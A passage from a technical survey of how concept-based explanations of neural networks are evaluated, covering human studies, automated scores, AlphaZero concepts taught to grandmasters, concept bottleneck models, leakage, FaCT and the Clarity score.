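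The same tasks work for text. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), 42 online workers took an intruder test with four highlighted passages per question. They also saw the three strongest examples of each concept with a summary, and rated the concept from 1 to 5 on consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility.

Ratings are easier to collect than the other results in this section, but harder to interpret. In one of its studies, *ConEx* reports average ratings of 8.3 out of 10 for the clarity of its concepts, 7.9 for their meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well they fit the class. Participants in that study didn't rate any other method's concepts, so there is no comparison to show whether these scores are high. Raters also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. Li and colleagues found that their raters mostly gave scores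 from 2 to 4 out of 5, which made the methods look more alike than they did on automated measures.

### Recognising a concept in a new example

*ConEx* also includes a harder test, in which 58 people saw a photograph with one concept highlighted, alongside examples of five candidate concepts from the same class. They chose the candidate that matched the highlighted area, marked the candidates they could recognise, and described those in a word or two. The researchers converted the descriptions into word vectors and measured their similarity. Ideally, descriptions of the same concept are similar and descriptions of different concepts are not.

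| Method | Correct matches | Concepts judged recognisable | Similarity of descriptions, same concept | Similarity of descriptions, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |

People were much worse at matching MCD's concepts than ACE's, and this difference probably isn't due to chance (p = 0.028). They called more of MCD's concepts recognisable, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.35). Asking people only which concepts they recognised would not have revealed that MCD's were so hard to match.

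The absolute scores are harder to interpret than the ranking. Participants could choose up to three of the five candidates, and *ConEx* doesn't specify how it scored multiple choices. If an answer counted as correct when any of the three choices was right, picking three at random would succeed 60% of the time, slightly better than ACE's score.

ConEx also had the advantage that its concepts had English names before it examined the classifier. It starts with a list of attributes written by a language model, such as "floppy ears", and finds them in photographs with a segmentation model, whereas ACE and MCD have to work with whatever groups the activations form. The study shows that people more easily recognise concepts that start out as words, which is useful to know when explaining a classifier to customers, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses those concepts.

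Matching tasks can also test whether networks have become easier to understand over time. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed people some images that activated a unit strongly and some that activated it weakly, then asked them which of two new images activated it more. Across more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine image models, units were no easier to interpret in larger models or in models trained on more data. No model's units were easier to interpret than those of GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

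This fits poorly with Cammarata's report that larger versions of an improved classifier have more specific neurons. The two studies used different networks, and only Zimmermann and colleagues tested people on new images. Running the matching task on Cammarata's networks would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

### Predicting what the model will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues made prediction the main test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022). Their 1,150 participants studied images with a classifier's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its output for new images without heatmaps. Removing the heatmaps matters because a heatmap over a dog's ears would reveal the answer "dog" even to someone who had learned nothing about the classifier. As a baseline, other participants did the task without ever seeing an explanation.

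Some heatmaps helped people discover that a classifier was telling huskies from wolves by the background, and some helped them learn to classify leaves. None helped with difficult ImageNet photographs. The study tested heatmaps and is several years old, but its lesson also applies to concepts. A method that helps people find one obvious fault may not help them with a classifier that has many subtle ones, so a single success is weak support for calling a method "useful".

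The 2025 study of text concepts also had a prediction task, with 24 participants. A study that small can detect a large benefit but could easily miss a modest one.

An explanation also has to be short enough for people to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations became much less practical with more than 32 concepts, although existing methods often use hundreds. Most of the image methods can stay within this limit for one class, but an SAE may not, even if it activates only a few of its features at a time. The top-k SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 used 64 features for each token, so explaining a sentence of 20 tokens would take up to 1,280 feature activations. The limit was found for explanations of images and may be different for text, but it is unlikely to be 40 times higher.

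### Deciding whether to believe the model

People who use a model often have to decide whether to accept its prediction. *HIVE* (2021) tested whether explanations help them decide, using nearly 1,000 participants and four kinds of explanation. Two kinds highlight regions of the picture, and two compare parts of it with stored prototypes. The explanations made people trust the predictions, including the wrong ones, and didn't help them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

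An ordinary accuracy score can hide this problem. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and its explanations persuade people to accept every prediction. Their decisions will be 90% accurate, which looks like a success. If researchers instead show them equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, the same people will be only 50% accurate. Researchers should therefore report separately how often people accept right predictions and how often they reject wrong ones. However, a study with this balance no longer resembles normal use, since people who see wrong predictions half the time may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

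Expertise doesn't remove the problem, since half of the physicians and medical students in Wagner and Schlippe's study trusted false AI diagnoses. Concept-based explanations may be especially persuasive to doctors because they cite the signs doctors use to justify diagnoses to each other. A study with clinicians would need to show them wrong diagnoses supported by convincing medical concepts and count how many they catch.

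### Other errors of judgement and the cost of preventing them

People easily mistake a plausible explanation for a true one. To detect this, researchers can include some explanations they know are false, such as ones with shuffled importance scores. If participants rate "zebra, because of the stripes" as highly when the model relied on grassland as when it relied on the stripes, their ratings measure plausibility. These controls use up part of the budget, and researchers should tell participants afterwards that some of the explanations were false.

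The choice of examples can make a method look better than it is. In its matching test, *ConEx* used the ten most influential concepts for each class and the ten most typical examples of each concept. This is reasonable if users will see only those concepts, but it leaves the others untested. The 2025 text study ran its intruder test on every concept each method extracted. If that is impractical, the next best choice is to test a random sample of concepts, with examples from the whole range of activations. Developers have an incentive to avoid this because the scores will usually be lower.

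An average rating hides disagreement between annotators. A concept that everyone rates 3 out of 5 gets the same average as one that half rate 1 and half rate 5. Researchers therefore need several people to judge each concept, which multiplies the number of judgments to collect, and they need to report how much those people agree. It also helps to check whether the disagreement follows a pattern. If experts and beginners describe a concept differently, it may need two names.

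Most participants are online workers, who may not resemble the people who will use the explanation. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) reduces the mismatch by using pictures of familiar things, so participants have to know what a bird is but not how to tell species apart. They can judge whether a highlighted patch shows a wing, but their answers can't show whether birders would find the concept useful. Using familiar things is also impossible with some kinds of data. Longo and colleagues point out that explanations of biological sequences or of several signals recorded over time are much harder to read than explanations of photographs. An online worker could not find the intruder among five stretches of DNA, so such studies need specialists.

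Large samples are harder to get when a study needs specialists. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 356 independent answers for each method. At 30 seconds per answer and the $10.50 an hour that the text study paid, 712 answers would cost about $62 in wages. The true cost would be higher, because answers from the same person aren't independent and the study would need more of them, but it would still be affordable. The same number of answers from radiologists would be expensive and hard to arrange. One compromise is to use online workers to reject incoherent concepts, and save the specialists' time for prediction and real decisions.

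### Substitutes for human raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use automated scores instead. Li and colleagues compared two kinds of automated score with ratings from three people, who scored concepts in the small language model Pythia-70M from 1 to 5. The raters scored the tokens that activated a concept separately from the tokens it made more likely.

The first substitute was simulation scoring, which relies on a language model. The second needs no language model as a judge. It converts the concept's top tokens into vectors and averages the cosine similarity of every pair. A concept whose top tokens are "north", "west" and "southern" gets a high score, while one with "task", "carbohydrates" and "musician" gets a low one. The rank correlations with the human ratings were:

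| Automated score | Ratings of activating tokens | Ratings of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation by a language model | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Similarity of activating tokens | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Similarity of output tokens | 0.23 | 0.80 |

The similarity scores tracked the ratings at least as well as the language model did, and cost far less. Simulation cost about $1 per concept and gave noticeably different results when Li and colleagues repeated it. The low correlations in the table show that a score based on what activates a concept barely predicts whether people will understand the concept's effect on the output, so one automated score can't measure how well people understand both.

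Kendall's τ is a stricter measure than the one that gave 0.70. It compares every pair of concepts and checks whether two sets of ratings put them in the same order. On activating tokens, the raters' average agreement with each other was 0.77, and the similarity score's agreement with them was 0.56. Without ties, this would mean that two raters order about 88% of pairs the same way, and the score agrees with raters on about 78%. The score is good enough to filter thousands of concepts but not to choose between two methods with close results, and Li and colleagues still recommend human evaluation for rigorous work.

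Similarity can also miss concepts that people would understand. A feature that fires on the last word of every sentence has unrelated top tokens, but someone who sees them in context could recognise the pattern at once. Conversely, a list of similar words can look clear even if the model doesn't use them as a group.

Language models can also take the tests designed for people. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland et al., 2026) trained SAEs on two image models' representations of CT and MRI scans. For each of 100 features per image model, the medical model MedGemma described five images that strongly activated the feature. A separate run of MedGemma was then given the same images and ranked five descriptions, including the right one. It ranked the right description first for 83 features of the general-purpose model DINOv3 and 70 features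 of the medical model BiomedParse, compared with about 20 expected from guessing.

These scores show that most of the descriptions fitted their images better than the alternatives did, but the test was easy in several ways:

- The 100 features were the most coherent ones by a separate score, out of thousands.
- The judge saw the images from which the descriptions were written, so the test didn't check whether a description fits new scans.
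- The same model wrote and judged the descriptions, so it could repeat its own mistakes. If it confuses two organs when it writes, it may confuse them again when it judges.
- Wesp and colleagues had trained SAEs on a randomly initialised model but left them out of this test. Descriptions of features from random language models can score well, so the missing comparison matters.

The study also excluded scans showing disease, so even a perfect score would not show that the features help with diagnosis. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step. A radiologist could do the same ranking task with new scans. Comparing the radiologist's choices with MedGemma's on even 50 features would show how far to trust the model on the rest.

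### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The most demanding test of understanding is to teach someone a new concept and see whether they can use it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tried this with chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human examples, and plays better than any person. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

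Schut and colleagues began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, of somewhat different strength, preferred different moves. Playing these positions well probably takes something that AlphaZero learned late in training. For each one, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with worse ones that it had considered. They then searched for a concept vector *v* with as few large entries as possible that satisfied

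$$v \cdot h_t^{+} \ge v \cdot h_t^{-} \quad \text{for every move } t$$

where *h*⁺ is the network's activation along the chosen continuation and *h*⁻ is its activation along a worse one. The concept is therefore something that AlphaZero's plan has more of than the alternatives throughout. The search also looked for concepts that the plan avoids, by reversing the inequality. (Taken literally, a vector of zeros satisfies the condition, so a working version also has to require a minimum difference.)

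Many of the vectors described familiar ideas or fitted only a single position, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether another network, the student, could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in less than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of these positions and was then tested on others. Students that trained on a concept's positions improved much more than those that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

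The second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it better than the human ones, however many directions they used:

$$\text{error with human directions} - \text{error with AlphaZero's directions} > 0$$

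This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original concepts passed both filters. "Novel" here means poorly represented in human games, so the filter would count an idea as new even if grandmasters knew it but rarely got the chance to play it.

An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names the four participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name for a concept or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

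| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One concept involved quiet moves that prepare an unusual long-term sacrifice. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the defence around the black king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up a queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles at first, but solved two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's continuations.

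Another concept, about valuing space over material, didn't transfer. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a later one because the opponent could hold on to an extra pawn. The 2023 version reports that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. These answers count as failures, although the players may have partly understood the idea.

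The improvement in puzzle performance may be real, but it is much less certain than Schut and colleagues report. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But the change on each concept is a whole number of puzzles, and whole numbers with this pattern and average must have a standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts.

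The design also doesn't establish whether the grandmasters learned the specific concepts. Studying AlphaZero's continuations may have led them to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues consider this less likely for players who routinely look for unusual ideas. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, although the researchers assigned them to the stages at random. They describe the study as a proof of concept and ask for a larger one.

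Adding a control group would help more than only adding players. Some of the student networks trained on random positions as a control, but every grandmaster studied the selected concepts. If other grandmasters studied the same number of ordinary AlphaZero positions and took the same final test, the difference between the groups would show how much players learned from the concepts themselves.

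## Building the concepts into the model

A researcher can train a network that must compute its output from human-understandable concepts, instead of searching a finished network for them. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) attribute the growing interest in such designs partly to doubts about whether explanations added after training are faithful.

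### Predicting the concepts first

The best-known design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). A *concept bottleneck model* predicts a score for each concept on a fixed list, then predicts the label from those scores alone. The formula is still *y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)), but *g*(*x*) now has one entry per named concept, and training pushes each entry towards the label people gave for that concept.

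Suppose a model grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using two concepts scored from 0 to 1:

$$\text{severity} = 1 \times \text{joint narrowing} + 2 \times \text{bone spur}$$

For one X-ray, the model scores narrowing at 0.2 and bone spur at 0.9, so the severity is 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.0. A radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and changes 0.9 to 0, which lowers the severity to 0.2.

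Koh and colleagues built models that use 10 concepts for knee X-rays and 112 concepts for photographs of 200 bird species. They trained the two parts in three ways. One of these, joint training, minimises the label error plus λ times the concept error, so a small λ can leave the concept error high.

| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: *f* learns from the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
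| Sequential: *f* learns from the predicted concepts | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint: *f* and *g* learn together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on birds but not on X-rays. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two of the predicted X-ray concepts with their recorded values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This simulates corrections by a radiologist whose only mistakes are those in the records. But in a joint X-ray model with a λ of 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

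### How a readable explanation can be false

Corrections can fail because of *leakage*, which occurs when a concept's score carries information about something other than that concept. Suppose a knee needs treatment if it has a bone spur, a narrowed joint or both. A jointly trained model might give "bone spur" a score of 0.1 when the knee has neither, 0.3 when it has only narrowing, and 0.9 when it has a spur. Both 0.1 and 0.3 round to 0, or "no spur", so the concept looks perfectly accurate. But the model can decide on treatment from this score alone by checking whether it exceeds 0.2. If a radiologist corrects the 0.3 to 0 because there is no spur, the model stops recommending treatment even though the joint is still narrowed.

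Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained models on an artificial task with the same either-or rule and saw this kind of extra structure in the scores, especially when λ was small. They define leakage about the label as

$$I(\hat C; Y) > I(C; Y)$$

where *Ĉ* is the predicted concept, *C* is its true value, *Y* is the label and *I* is *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. If each sign appears in half of all knees, independently, the true value of "bone spur" provides 0.31 bits of information about treatment. The leaky score provides all 0.81 bits.

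A second measure from Parisini and colleagues detects concept scores that reveal too much about other concepts. Low values on these measures do not always mean that a model uses its concepts to predict the label. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary bottleneck had a label leakage of 0.052 and a design called ECBM had only 0.002, but ECBM predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

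*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a more intuitive test for leakage. It takes the concepts least related to the label and compares how well their true values and their predicted values identify the label. If the predicted values do better, they contain leaked information about the label.

Changing the list of concepts can also expose a problem. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that some models exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes when the "concepts" were random strings or terms from Roman law. In these models, both the step from image to concepts and the step from concepts to label are linear, so the second can undo the first. Suppose the network represents an image by two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the best score for a label is 3*a* + *b*. If the two meaningless concepts have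 scores *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, the model can recover it exactly:

$$2(a + b) + 1(a - b) = 3a + b$$

Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear layer before the concepts, which makes accuracy depend on which concepts are chosen. This keeps the model from doing equally well with an arbitrary list of concepts, but even with a sensible list, the concept scores can still carry information beyond the concepts themselves.

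### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Most research on bottleneck models uses CUB, a set of bird photographs. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the attributes annotators recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas widely used bottleneck models identify more than 70%. The named attributes could support accuracy above 37.5%, because only one online worker annotated each photograph and yes-or-no answers leave out detail. But the gap is large enough to suggest that bottleneck models use much more than those attributes.

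The training labels encourage models to predict attributes that are out of view. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, by majority vote, even if a photograph showed only the head. These labels match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet Koh and colleagues' models matched the labels about 97% of the time. A model can achieve this by recognising the species and then predicting its usual attributes.

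Saralajew and colleagues then restricted each concept score to a small patch of the image. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even so, some scores for bodies, wings and tails relied on the bird's head. They also tested a *concept embedding model*, which passes a list of numbers for each concept to the label predictor instead of a single score. Covering the part of the bird that a concept describes barely changed the model's score for that concept.

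### Preventing leakage or accepting some of it

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes several remedies. Designers can add unnamed concepts, let the label predictor see the image through a side channel, separate the image into independent factors first, or model the concepts as probabilities. With the first two, the named scores don't have to carry all the information the label predictor uses, but part of the reasoning then happens outside the explanation. None of the ten designs the survey compares has all six of the protections and properties it lists.

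A stricter remedy is to train the two parts separately and pass on only yes-or-no values. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by definition. Sinha and Zhang state that yes-or-no values leak more than graded ones, which conflicts with the other studies here. Saralajew and colleagues point out that if every bird of a species has the same labels, the pattern of 112 yes-or-no values can still identify the species.

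*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model designed not to leak was 47.6% accurate. A model with 500 additional unnamed numbers was 73.3% accurate, predicted the named concepts about as well and responded better to corrections. Training penalized the second model for predicting the wrong label when the true concepts replaced its predicted ones, so it had to learn to use corrections.

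Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models, and on average 4.3 were the same. This shows that the leaky model gives the named concepts large weights, but 500 small weights could add up to more than five large ones. The extra 26 points of accuracy come from information that a list of 22 concepts can't explain. A birder who wants to correct the model may accept that, but not an auditor looking for a hidden influence.

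### FaCT and exact contributions

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) requires neither a list of concepts nor labels for them. It inserts a sparse autoencoder (SAE) into an image classifier and passes the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers. The prediction therefore depends only on the SAE's features, and anything the SAE fails to reconstruct can't affect it.

The rest of the classifier consists of *B-cos* layers, which make it possible to divide the output exactly among the concepts. A B-cos unit multiplies its weighted sum by a measure of how well the input *x* lines up with its weights *w*, which have length 1:

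$$\text{output} = (w \cdot x)\,|\cos(w, x)|^{B-1}$$

Take *B* = 2, *x* = (4, 3) and *w* = (0, 1). The weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. Ordinary weights of (0, 0.6) would give the same result for this input. Each layer therefore acts as a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input, and a chain of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The score for a label is then exactly

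$$\text{score} = \sum_k \text{contribution of concept } k$$

This works at any layer, whereas ICE's sum is exact only at the last layer. In one photograph, an early-layer concept for yellow supplied 4.3% of the "school bus" score. The method also traces each concept back to the pixels that activated it. When the model mistook basketball for volleyball, the contributions showed that concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had supported both labels.

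The contributions do not show exactly what would happen without a concept, because removing it also changes the weights. They still predicted importance well in a deletion test, where removing the concepts with the largest contributions lowered the score faster than removing those ranked highest by gradients or Sobol indices.

On ImageNet, FaCT's accuracy was less than 3% below that of the same B-cos networks without an SAE, across three architectures. That gap doesn't include any accuracy lost by using B-cos layers instead of ordinary ones. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also compare FaCT with ordinary versions of two of the architectures and describe its accuracy as competitive.

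To test whether a concept responds to the same thing in different pictures, FaCT uses a separate image model, DINOv2, to convert the area that activates the concept in each picture into a vector. The consistency score is the average similarity of these vectors across pictures, minus the similarity for randomly chosen areas. Random areas have a similarity of about 0.40 within a single class but almost zero across all of ImageNet, so without the subtraction, a concept limited to one class would look consistent even if it responded to random areas. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the B-cos network's own neurons.

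In the user study, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable 200 FaCT concepts and 60 neurons were, from 1 to 5, and rated the FaCT concepts much higher. Some participants saw a given FaCT concept with the pixels that activated it highlighted, and others saw it without highlighting. Highlighting raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about 0.5 on average. The gain for the hardest concepts is less certain because the researchers selected those that had averaged 2.5 or less without highlighting. Only about four people rated each version, so some of these averages were probably low by chance and would have been higher with different raters, even without highlighting. The ratings measure only how well people felt they understood the concepts.

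Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful concept isn't necessarily interpretable, and that participants gave some concepts low ratings. They do not know whether a model without those concepts could perform as well. Naming the concepts is also still a problem. When they applied an automatic naming tool, the best of its top three names for the "limbs" concept was "flexible", so a reader would get an exact contribution for a concept with a misleading name.

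### Measuring what flexibility costs

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, study the freedom of a bottleneck model to improve its accuracy by using concepts that are not in the picture. They call this *flexibility*, and their *Clarity* score penalises it:

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{sparsity}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{precision}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{accuracy}}}$$

Sparsity is the share of concepts that are inactive for a picture, and precision is the share of active concepts that are correct. A low value for any of the three lowers the result sharply. On CUB, with all 312 of its attributes, the most accurate model and the one with the highest Clarity were very different:

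| | Most accurate | Highest Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Source of concept scores | CLIP, without attribute labels | A predictor trained on attribute labels |
| Species accuracy | 83.2% | 77.5% |
| Sparsity | 0.837 | 0.966 |
| Precision | 0.153 | 0.538 |
| Clarity | 0.33 | 0.72 |

For a typical bird, the most accurate model lists about 51 attributes, about 8 of them correct, while the other lists about 11, about 6 of them correct. CLIP's attribute scores were barely better than chance at distinguishing present from absent attributes, yet the model built on them was better at naming the species. Some apparent errors may be mistakes by CUB's annotators, but these would affect both models.

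Panousis and Marcos showed each of 50 people the active concepts for 30 images, along with each concept's contribution, and asked whether the model had classified each image correctly. People answered on a scale from −2 (almost surely wrong) to 2 (almost surely right), and a model's average answer was its "trust" score. Trust had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with precision and −0.47 with accuracy.

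The reported p-values imply that these correlations are based on only eight models, too few to show that Clarity is better than precision alone. The negative correlation with accuracy could also be due to chance (p = 0.24). More importantly, the trust score doesn't measure whether people were right, so the study shows that people trust short lists of correct attributes, but not that such lists help them catch the model's mistakes. *HIVE* found that explanations can make people trust wrong predictions too.

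### When to build the concepts in

A bottleneck model is a good choice when a team has to train a new model anyway, specialists agree on the relevant concepts, and someone will be present to correct the model's mistakes about those concepts. Arthritis grading is a good fit because radiologists already use signs such as bone spurs to assign the grade. On the X-rays, a bottleneck model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match an ordinary network. When Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto unfamiliar backgrounds, bottleneck models misidentified 48–50% of them, compared with 63% for the ordinary network.

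The main drawback is the labelling work. CUB has 11,788 photographs and 312 attributes, which makes about 3.7 million judgments. This work is easier to justify in medicine, where a doctor may already be examining each image. Using a language model or CLIP to supply the concepts takes less work but risks low precision, as in the Clarity study. If no one can list the concepts in advance, FaCT is a better fit for an image classifier, provided the team can use B-cos layers and accept some concepts that nobody can interpret.

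Neither approach explains an ordinary model that is already in use. A bank could train a bottleneck model to replace its loan model, but the new model's concepts wouldn't show why the old one rejected last year's applicants.

Before relying on a bottleneck model, a team should check that correcting the model's concept scores improves its predictions on new cases, and that covering the evidence for a concept lowers that concept's score. The team should also retrain the model with a meaningless list of concepts. If the accuracy stays the same, the named concepts do not explain the predictions.
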